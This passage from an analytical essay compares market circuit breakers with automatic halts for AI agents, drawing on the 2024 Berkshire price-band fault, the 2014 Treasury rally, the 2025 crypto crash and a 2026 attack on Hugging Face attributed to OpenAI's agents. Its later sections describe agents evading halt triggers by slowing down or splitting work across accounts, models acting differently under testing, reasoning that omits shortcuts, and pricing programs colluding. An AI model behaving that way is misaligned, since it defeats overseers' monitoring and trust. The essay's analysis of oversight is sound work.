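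The fault triggered pauses in up to 40 stocks. The worst affected was Berkshire Hathaway's Class A share, which fell from about $622,000 to about $185 in a few seconds at about 9:50 a.m. A correct price band would have blocked any trade below roughly $560,000.

A wrong band doesn't by itself explain why anyone would sell at $185. Joe Saluzzi of the broker Themis Trading believed the bands were so far from real prices that brokers' systems cancelled their orders as soon as the bands arrived, which emptied the order books. Sell orders would then have traded against whatever stray bids were left. His account is plausible, but he was outside the organisations involved. The CTA and NYSE statements do not explain the trades, and Saluzzi had complained on the day that the official explanation did not make sense.

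The switch to the second data centre also exposed a software defect at IEX, a smaller exchange, which had to change its own procedures for such a switch.

The processor was working again by 10:27, but Berkshire's Class A shares did not reopen until 11:35:54. For nearly two hours, investors saw $185.10 as the last price, although the company's Class B shares, which usually move with the Class A shares, seemed to trade more normally, as AccessWDUN reported. Many small investors placed market orders, apparently hoping to buy a $622,000 share for $185.

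| Berkshire Hathaway Class A, 3 June 2024 | Price |
|---|---|
| Before the fault | About $622,000 |
| Lowest trades, about 9:50 a.m. | About $185 |
| Reopening auction, 11:35:54 a.m. | $648,000 |
| Peak, 98 seconds later | $741,971 |
| Close | $631,110 |

The price then dropped more than $100,000 within seconds of the peak. The figures come from *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024* (Galik, 2024), a letter to the SEC from the chief executive of Interactive Brokers. The firm had a stake in the matter because many of the buyers were its customers. It took over a substantial portion of their trades and lost about $48 million, according to its *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024).

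The bands worked correctly after the reopening and still let the price rise by 14.5% in 98 seconds. Berkshire's Class A shares are in Tier 2, so they can trade up to 10% from the reference price. With a reference price of $648,000, the upper band would have been $712,800. To allow a trade at $741,971, the reference price must have risen to at least $674,500. This was possible because there were no earlier trades to average after the halt, so the reference price rose with the prices buyers paid.

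The NYSE cancelled all trades between 9:50 and 9:51 a.m. at or below $603,718.30, according to KION. That price is 3% below about $622,390, and 3% is the exchanges' usual threshold for cancelling trades in expensive shares. The reopening price of $648,000 was also more than 3% away from $622,000. But some years after LULD became permanent, the exchanges changed their rules and must now let almost any regular-hours trade inside a published band stand, so the NYSE and the other exchanges refused to cancel the high trades.

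Galik asked the SEC to narrow the bands for very expensive shares and to give exchanges back the power to cancel trades inside the band in extraordinary cases. Restoring that power would bring back the uncertainty that frightened buyers away on 6 May 2010. Anyone who sold above $700,000 on 3 June could tell from the published rules that the trade would stand, and offers from such sellers bring a price back down.

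He argued more convincingly that many of the hopeful buyers would probably have withdrawn their orders if the NYSE had cancelled the $185 trades and corrected the displayed price before the reopening. The NYSE cancelled the trades only shortly before 4 p.m., hours after the reopening. He also suggested blending the last orderly price before the halt into the reference price for the first five or ten minutes. Neither change requires an official to judge afterwards which trades were fair.

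The exchange also said it was separating the morning's pauses caused by wrong bands from the correct ones, so that it could consider cancelling trades (Markets Media, *NYSE Equities*, 2024). James Angel, a finance professor, asked how anyone could cancel a halt afterwards. An investor who could not sell for two hours cannot get that time back, and there is no agreed way to put a price on it.

Much less public information exists about this failure than about the one in 2023. The UTP Plan (2024) summary of a September meeting of the committees that run the data processors mentions a discussion of how to distribute halt messages but does not describe the faulty release. In June 2025 the NYSE added a "SIP halt" to its rules, according to PRIA's *NYSE Tweaks Trading Halt Rules for Smoother Market Data*. The rule lets a listing exchange stop trading when a data processor fails, and a person makes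 that decision.

### The Treasury market, 15 October 2014

United States government bonds, or Treasuries, have no equivalent of the market-wide halt. Dealers and trading firms trade them on several electronic platforms and directly with one another, while Treasury futures trade at the CME under its own safeguards.

On 15 October 2014 the ten-year Treasury yield, which falls when the security's price rises, moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points and closed only 0.06 points below its opening level. Weak retail sales figures at 8:30 a.m. explained part of the morning's fall. But between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. the yield dropped 0.16 points and rebounded, with no news to explain it.

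Five United States agencies, including the Treasury, the SEC and the CFTC, found no single cause for the episode in a joint staff report published in July 2015. The order books had thinned before the sharpest move, and fast trading firms accounted for more than half of the trading. Those firms kept their bid-ask spreads narrow but quoted smaller quantities, while banks widened their spreads or briefly stopped offering to sell.

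Trading continued throughout, and the price recovered in minutes without a common halt. This weakens the case that the E-mini needed its five-second pause in 2010. However, Treasuries may recover more easily than shares, because investors know exactly what the bonds will pay and can tell sooner when a price is wrong.

A threshold borrowed from the share market would not have helped. A 0.16-point fall in the ten-year yield raises the bond's price by roughly 1.4%, a very sharp move for a Treasury but well inside the 5% band for a large company's shares. A tighter threshold would sometimes stop the market on days of important economic news, when investors most need to trade. Halting only one platform would send traders to the others, and the futures market would have to stop at the same time.

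The agencies took nine months to publish their findings, partly because no regulator had a full record of Treasury trades. FINRA began collecting reports of those trades from its members in July 2017.

### Crypto trading, 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on exchanges worldwide, without a shared halt, a common price feed or a single regulator. On Friday 10 October 2025, after the US stock market closed, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin, which had traded at about $122,000 that day, fell below $105,000, and many smaller coins fell much further. The lowest prices came at about 5:20 p.m. New York time.

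The automatic rules on these exchanges made the fall faster. Many traders use perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire, and buy them mostly with borrowed money. A trader who puts up $1,000 for a $10,000 position loses the full $1,000 if the price falls 10%. The exchange's software therefore sells the position before that point, whatever the price. The sale pushes the price down and can trigger the forced sale of another trader's position, much as stop-loss orders did in 2010.

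The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of forced closures in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. The true figure was probably higher, because some exchanges do not publish every closure.

When forced sales do not raise enough to cover losses, an exchange can close other traders' profitable positions, a practice called auto-deleveraging. Several exchanges did this on 10 October. It protects the exchange from unpaid debts, but it can remove one side of a hedge. A trader who owned a small coin and had bet against bitcoin to offset the risk could have the bet closed and still hold the coin as its price collapsed.

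Binance, the largest exchange, also had a pricing problem like those of 2023 and 2024. It let traders use USDe, a token designed to stay close to one dollar, as security for their positions, and valued it at the price on its own order book. USDe fell to about 65 cents there while it remained close to a dollar elsewhere, so the software closed positions whose security had hardly lost value. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation for this and similar errors in pricing two other tokens. It said the worst of the mispricing came at least 15 minutes after the market's low. If so, the mispricing added to traders' losses but did not start the crash.

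Most information about that evening comes from the exchanges and from data firms that rely on them. No regulator has an equivalent of the CME's audit trail for all these venues, so it is uncertain how much of the fall forced selling caused.

A halt at one exchange would have stopped its forced sales, but it would also have kept its customers from selling or adding money while prices continued to move elsewhere. Their positions could have been worthless by the time trading resumed. A common halt would require the exchanges to agree on which price to watch, what threshold triggers a halt and how to notify one another, and many of them compete by never closing.

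## Whether automatic halts suit failures of AI systems

AI agents are programs built on AI models that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, such as placing orders or logging in to other computers. They can work faster than people can follow, so some regulators and researchers want automatic halts for them too, like those in share markets. (AI researchers also use "circuit breakers" for something unrelated, a way of training a model to break off when it starts to produce harmful output.)

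The argument depends on seven premises, and share trading in the United States meets most of them.

| Premise | How United States share trading meets it |
|---|---|
| The failure outruns human decisions | On 6 May 2010 the Dow went from 3.9% down to 9.16% down in five minutes |
| It shows in a signal that computers measure continuously and few people can dispute | The halt system receives a new value of the S&P 500 every second |
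| All the activity passes a point where someone can stop it | Every trading venue must obey the same halt |
| Stopping is safe | Investors keep their shares and wait 15 minutes |
| The harm done before the stop is small or reversible | Prices can recover, and exchanges can cancel some of the worst trades |
| Those who are halted do not game the trigger | Uncertain, because some traders may sell early to beat a halt |
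| People use the time gained | Traders send in new orders for the reopening auction |

Some conditions for a useful halt can make up for others. If a halt causes almost no disruption, a signal that is often wrong will do, and if false alarms are rare, people will tolerate a disruptive halt. But some conditions have no substitute, such as control over a point the activity must pass through, without which nobody can halt it.

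The argument for automatic halts is easier to make for AI agents that trade in financial markets than for agents that act across computer networks, as in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July the AI company OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report.

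### Who has proposed halts

In *Advances in Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of its October 2024 report on financial stability, the International Monetary Fund recommended that regulators and trading venues consider whether crashes that start in AI-driven trading call for new halts or different thresholds. It warned that badly designed halts could make volatility worse. At the time, it judged the risks from AI in markets to be contained.

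In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* proposed monitoring risks from AI through surveys and talks with firms, and did not propose new halts. Firms had told the Bank that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. That October, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets yet, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

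The Bank's position then shifted. A parliamentary committee had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach, and in April 2026 it replied that it was already simulating how AI agents might trade, focusing on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, told a central bankers' conference in Portugal that the Bank was working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank on whether agents herd and what officials could do about it (*Agents of change*, 2026). The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* quotes her as including among the possible responses "circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

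A halt reserved for crashes caused by AI would be very hard to operate, because someone would have to establish the cause while prices were falling. In 2010 that took investigators 147 days, and their explanation was still disputed. In practice, price would have to trigger the halt regardless of who or what was selling, as it does with existing halts. The Bank is still concerned. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall said in November that trading agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Later that month, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the committee had examined what happens when many agents react to similar information.

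Proposals outside finance are more general. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) uses the flash crash as an example of automated systems destabilising one another, and argues that testing agents one at a time will miss such failures. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, suggests that agents could trade in a separate market, with a barrier to limit how far a crash would spread into the human economy. Their later *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) lists circuit breakers among the controls such a market should have.

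Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers, to let the person in charge halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Unlike an automatic halt, this depends on a person noticing the problem and deciding to press the button. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include trading.

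### Whether the failure outruns people

Some trading failures clearly happen too fast for people to respond, and AI may speed up others. The IMF measured how the S&P 500 moved after the Federal Reserve published the minutes of its meetings, which are long and hard to read quickly. In recent years, the price move in the first seconds has predicted the move after 15 minutes better than it used to. But the comparison covers only 15 releases in each period and splits the periods at 2017, when researchers published the design behind today's language models. Traders could not have used such models widely until years later, so other improvements in trading technology may explain much of the change.

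Herding, which worries the Bank of England most, may happen much more slowly. If many funds used similar models, and those models all advised selling the same shares over two weeks, the market-wide halt would not trigger, as it did not during the slow fall of November 2026. Nor should it, because people would have plenty of time to see what was happening.

The attack on Hugging Face was also slow compared with the 2010 flash crash. It lasted three days, long enough for a person who knew about it to intervene. Companies usually detect an attack before they announce it, so it is unclear from the dates when staff at either company first noticed something odd. But OpenAI, the company best placed to shut down its own agents, connected them with the attack a week after it ended.

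An automatic rule might have helped for a reason other than speed. The attack began on a Saturday, when most companies have fewer people on duty, but automated monitoring does not drop off at weekends. The case for automation on networks may therefore rest less on reaction time than on the difficulty of having people watch everything all the time. Both can matter, since an agent that takes days to finish a task may take milliseconds to carry out its most damaging step.

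### Whether there is a signal to act on

A price can trigger a halt without anyone knowing who is trading or why. The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) mechanism would pause a stock that AI agents were dumping just as it would pause one that pension funds were dumping, so exchanges do not need a special detector for AI.

People cannot tell from the price alone whether the agents are wrong. In early 2024 a typing error in the results of the ride-hailing company Lyft forecast an improvement of 500 basis points in a measure of profitability instead of 50. Frazier recounts how trading programs rushed to buy, and the shares rose about 60% in after-hours trading, when LULD bands do not apply. The jump showed that something had happened, but people had to read the results to see that the figure was wrong.

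Some failures never cause the sudden move that would trigger a halt. In *Move Fast and Break Things*, an article on law and the speed of computers, Chesterman (2020) explains how shops' pricing programs can collude without any agreement. If a rival instantly matches every price cut, cutting prices wins no customers, and the programs may learn that raising prices together is more profitable. Prices then stay too high without moving sharply, so a threshold for sudden moves would never be reached. The same would be true of trading agents that learned to keep the gap between bids and offers wide.

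Networks have no equivalent of a price that could trigger a halt. An operator can measure an agent's actions per minute, the data it sends out, the money it spends or the number of computers it contacts, but legitimate work also raises these numbers. An agent that copies a whole database may be stealing it or making a backup that somebody asked for, depending on what its instructions allowed.

Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, of which 10 are harmful. A good detector that catches nearly all 10 and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest would still raise about 500 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in fifty would be real. If each alarm stopped one agent and delayed $20 worth of work, the false alarms would cost $10,000 a day, which is worth paying if each harmful task would do more than $1,000 of damage. Stopping every agent at each alarm would halt all their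 work about every three minutes.

Halting the whole market is drastic, but it is acceptable because a 7% fall in a day is so rare. For AI agents on a network, a weak sign of failure can justify cutting off one agent, much as a kill switch stops one trading program, but only a very strong sign could justify stopping them all.

Who can see the signal also matters. Public data processors publish share prices to everyone, but the records of what an agent did belong to the company that runs it, and the victim sees only what arrives at its own computers. Four days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's finding. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes Breeden as asking whether the financial system can "observe and contain" what agents do. On an open network, observing is harder than containing.

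### Whether all the activity passes a point of control

Trading venues are the obvious place to stop an agent in share trading, but brokers can also do so through their checks under the market access rule. An exchange can stop one program without stopping its owner's other business only if it knows which orders the program sent. According to Chesterman, Germany already requires traders to flag algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm. Extending that requirement to AI agents would be a modest step.

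No single exchange can halt currency trading, because banks and trading firms deal directly with each other and on many platforms around the world. The pound fell about 6% overnight in 2016, which analysts attributed to algorithmic trading. The IMF expects AI to connect more asset types, countries and venues, so a halt in one place would increasingly leave the same agents trading in others.

Ordinary commerce has even less machinery for automatic halts. Peter Atanasoff, a former consultant, described to IT Brew a retailer whose agents follow a rule to order a year's stock from China at the best price they can find. If tariff news led many retailers' agents to do this at once, they would bid up prices, and he noted that such marketplaces have no circuit breakers. Some online marketplaces could build one because a single company runs the site. Chesterman mentions a case on Amazon in which two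 sellers' pricing programs raised the price of a book about flies to nearly $24 million. A cap on daily price increases would have prevented it.

For agents on networks, the point of control is usually the computer that runs the model. An agent that depends on a company's servers for every decision stops when the company cuts it off, although programs it has already started elsewhere may keep running. The victim can block what arrives at its own systems, but an agent blocked at one entry point can try another. If someone runs a downloaded model on their own machines, no outside company can switch it off. The DeepMind researchers' separate market is partly an attempt to create a point of control, but it can stop only the agents that stay inside it.

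A control point at a major model supplier would have the opposite problem of stopping too much. If hundreds of firms used the same model, cutting it off would stop every agent that depended on it, including those doing useful work.

### Whether stopping is safe

Unlike a halt for everyone, a halt for AI agents alone would not treat buyers and sellers alike. If the agents had become important market makers, halting them would remove their bids, as market makers' own pauses did on 6 May 2010. The IMF warns that firms' automatic limits can have this effect when many are triggered together, and such limits are common. In a Dutch survey of energy traders, 14 of 15 algorithms had position limits and 13 had price limits.

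The IMF also raises the possibility that AI models would shut down in an event unlike anything in their training data, such as the 2020 pandemic, leaving people to handle an enormous number of trades. Firms that have relied on agents for years may no longer employ enough people who can trade without them, so an AI-only halt becomes more dangerous as agents become more useful. This is a good reason to halt the whole market or one faulty program rather than one kind of trader.

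On networks, whether an agent can be stopped safely depends on what it is doing. An agent that is drafting a report can stop at any moment. An agent that is moving customer records to a new database, deleting each from the old one as it goes, would leave the records split between the two if it stopped partway. Programmers have long handled this problem by dividing work into steps that the system either completes or undoes, and agents could work in the same way. The AI Act's phrase "a safe state" reflects the fact that where a system stops matters as well as whether it stops.

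Some services also cannot wait for a halt to end. The Bank of England considers a scenario in which firms rely heavily on a few suppliers' models and one of those models fails, which could leave many firms unable to make time-critical payments. The Bank had accidental outages in mind, and cites the faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted computers worldwide in July 2024. Automatically halting the same model would have the same effect, whatever the reason for the halt.

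### What happens before the stop

Market halts deliberately allow some damage. The S&P 500 has to fall 7% before the first halt, and investors who sold on the way down may have sold too cheaply. Most of that loss is a transfer to other investors, and prices can recover.

Many harms on a network can't be reversed. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but it cannot undo the theft of a password or recover every copy of a stolen document. Chesterman describes such harm as "uncontainable", because information crosses the world almost at once and reaches places where no court order applies. A halt triggered by signs of damage would therefore often come too late.

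LULD is a better model than the market-wide halt for this kind of harm, because its price bands block trades outside a set range before they happen. The equivalent for an agent is a set of permissions. An agent without access to the customer database can't leak it, and an agent that needs a person's approval to send files outside the company can't send them unnoticed. Permissions sometimes block legitimate work, just as price bands sometimes block legitimate trades.

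A cap on an agent's speed can limit harm that its permissions allow, but only if somebody is watching. An agent capped at reading 1,000 customer records an hour, enough for its normal work, could still take 72,000 over 72 hours. After false rumours had led to violence in India, WhatsApp put a similar limit on people in 2019, restricting how many accounts could receive a forwarded message. The limit slows every message, true or false, which gives corrections a better chance of catching up.

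### Whether agents would game the trigger

Traders may already rush to sell before an expected halt, which is known as the magnet effect, and AI agents might cause a halt on purpose. The Bank of England suggests that a trading model could learn that it makes more money in periods of stress and then try to cause them, without its owner intending it or noticing.

Suppose an agent learned that a stock often rebounds after a trading pause. It could sell heavily, hold the price at the edge of the band for 15 seconds to trigger a pause, and then buy a larger quantity in the reopening auction. A person who did this on purpose would risk a charge of manipulation. The plan is expensive because the agent has to outsell everyone who thinks the shares are cheap, and the plan fails if the price keeps falling.

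The evidence that AI trading agents could manipulate markets comes mainly from simulations. The IMF describes one by Fan, Pelger and Yu in which an agent with better information than its competitors held an eighth of the market's buying power. The competitors split the rest equally, and all the agents learned from experience. The informed agent was most likely to start a small, self-sustaining price bubble when it had only two competitors. With more competitors, manipulation became harder and the price stayed closer to the asset's true value.

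The simulation lends some support to the economist Tyler Cowen, who, Frazier reports, thinks more AI would make crashes less likely because competition will produce many models that trade in different ways. But many firms may buy from the same few suppliers and train on the same data. The people the IMF consulted named herding and market concentration as a main risk. More agents would help only if they differed, and regulators will find that hard to check from outside.

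On a network, an agent has a plainer reason to avoid a trigger, because being stopped would keep it from finishing its task. It could stay under the threshold by working more slowly or dividing the task among several accounts. Breeden mentioned evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real use, according to The Business Times. A threshold based on tests might then be badly wrong, much as China's exchanges misjudged theirs by using price records from before the rule existed.

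Companies that run AI agents have an advantage over stock exchanges in designing automatic halts. An exchange has good reason to publish its thresholds, but a company does not have to disclose them to its agents. It can keep the thresholds secret, change them often, and run the halt on computers the agents cannot reach.

### Whether people would use the time

Chesterman points out that halts were meant to give panicking investors time to make "rational" decisions, and that trading programs do not generally lack that kind of rationality. The NYSE now says halts are meant to give investors time to take in information.

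That explanation works for agents only if their information changes during the halt. An agent that sold at 10:00 because of a headline will probably sell again at 10:15 if it has the same headline and the same model. In the Nasdaq and Tokyo studies, traders used pauses to place orders against the price move, and an agent that can see those orders may act differently. If most traders used similar models, there would be few such orders, and a halt would only postpone the fall unless people stepped in to buy.

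A share market can restart on a timetable because its reopening auction finds a new price without anyone having to explain the fall. Agents on a network have no such auction, so after one is stopped, somebody has to find out what it did and whether it would do it again. A fifteen-minute stop would have been almost useless after the attack on Hugging Face, when it took a week just to identify whose agents were involved. The stop would have to last until someone had an answer, and because longer stops cost more, operators would be tempted to restart too early.

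Investigators cannot rely on an agent's own account of a failure. IT Brew cites April 2025 research by the AI company Anthropic, which found that models that write out their reasoning often failed to mention outside help or shortcuts they had used. Investigators need records that the agent did not write, as the CFTC had in the CME's audit trail. An automatic halt for agents therefore does little good without such records and a person with authority to keep the agent switched off.

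### When there is no referee

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, makes a well-known objection to borrowing halts from finance in *Army of None* (2018). If two countries' autonomous weapons reacted to each other within milliseconds, a mistake by one could grow into what he calls a "flash war" before any commander understood it. No outside authority can stop both armies at once, as a stock exchange can stop all its traders.

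A halt in share trading is tolerable because it binds everyone, so no investor loses by stopping while a rival carries on, but an army that stops alone may be destroyed. Two governments could agree on automatic halts in advance, but each would need to confirm, in the middle of a fight, that the other's weapons had really stopped. The International Committee of the Red Cross called in 2019 for AI systems in war to operate at "human speed" rather than "machine speed". This approach tries to prevent a race for speed instead of interrupting one, but each side would still fear being the slower one.

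Scharre's objection applies to some agents on networks. A criminal who runs agents on rented or stolen computers will ignore any halt, and the victim can only defend itself. The objection applies much less to the Hugging Face case, because the agents belonged to OpenAI, which had good reason to stop them. No referee had to force OpenAI to act, but someone had to find out that it was the company to call. Stock exchanges dealt with a similar problem after the flash crash by keeping a telephone line permanently open to one another. AI developers and the companies that host their work could set up something similar cheaply.

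### Faster human judgement

Chesterman objects to slowing computers down as a general policy. He accepts that slowing them may be the only way to keep using laws written for people, but he calls the approach "unsustainable" and thinks it would destroy much of the value of fast systems. He would instead create new rules and institutions and let AI systems help investigate and enforce the law.

This objection is strong against slowing everything but weaker against halts, because LULD leaves ordinary trading at full speed and pauses the average security about once a year. Chesterman's narrower claim, that halts solve only some of the problems of speed, is stronger, since collusion never trips a trigger and leaked information spreads despite a halt.

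The alternative to an automatic halt is a person who decides quickly with a machine's help. That person would not be expected to approve everything an agent does, since Breeden has called a human check on every action unlikely to be realistic, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). If an agent takes ten actions a minute and a person needs half a minute to check each one, one agent would keep five people busy.

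Machines can reduce the number of alarms that people have to check. In the earlier example, the company had about 510 alarms a day, which would take more than 42 hours of staff time at five minutes each. If an AI assistant could correctly dismiss four-fifths of the false ones, about 110 would remain, or roughly nine hours of work. The assistant could also collect the agent's instructions and records before anyone looked, so people would have more information when they checked an alarm.

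Regulators are trying similar tools. By 2023, 79% of advanced economies had adopted some new technology for supervision, up from 50% a year earlier, according to the IMF. Many of these tools do simpler jobs, such as checking data, so the figure doesn't show that officials can now respond in seconds. Frazier describes a more ambitious plan from Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT. Large institutions would send regulators encrypted reports of their activities, and a computer would combine them without revealing whose they were. Regulators would get something like a weather forecast for markets and could see when many firms were about to sell the same thing. Unlike a halt, this would give them more time before a crash.

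This approach has the advantage Subrahmanyam claimed for officials' discretion, which is that a person can consider more than one number. It suits failures that are slow and hard to interpret, such as herding over several weeks or a three-day attack on a network. It could not have stopped the E-mini's last fall in 2010, which took about half a second. At that speed a machine would have to make the decision, and the result would be an automatic halt with an unpublished rule.

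Assisted judgement can also fail in less obvious ways. If the official's assistant uses the same model as the agents it watches, it may make the same mistakes and so fail to flag them. People also tend to accept a computer's advice when they are short of time. The AI Act requires developers to help overseers guard against this habit, known as automation bias. An official who approves every recommendation within ten seconds is no longer exercising judgement, but would still be blamed for the result.
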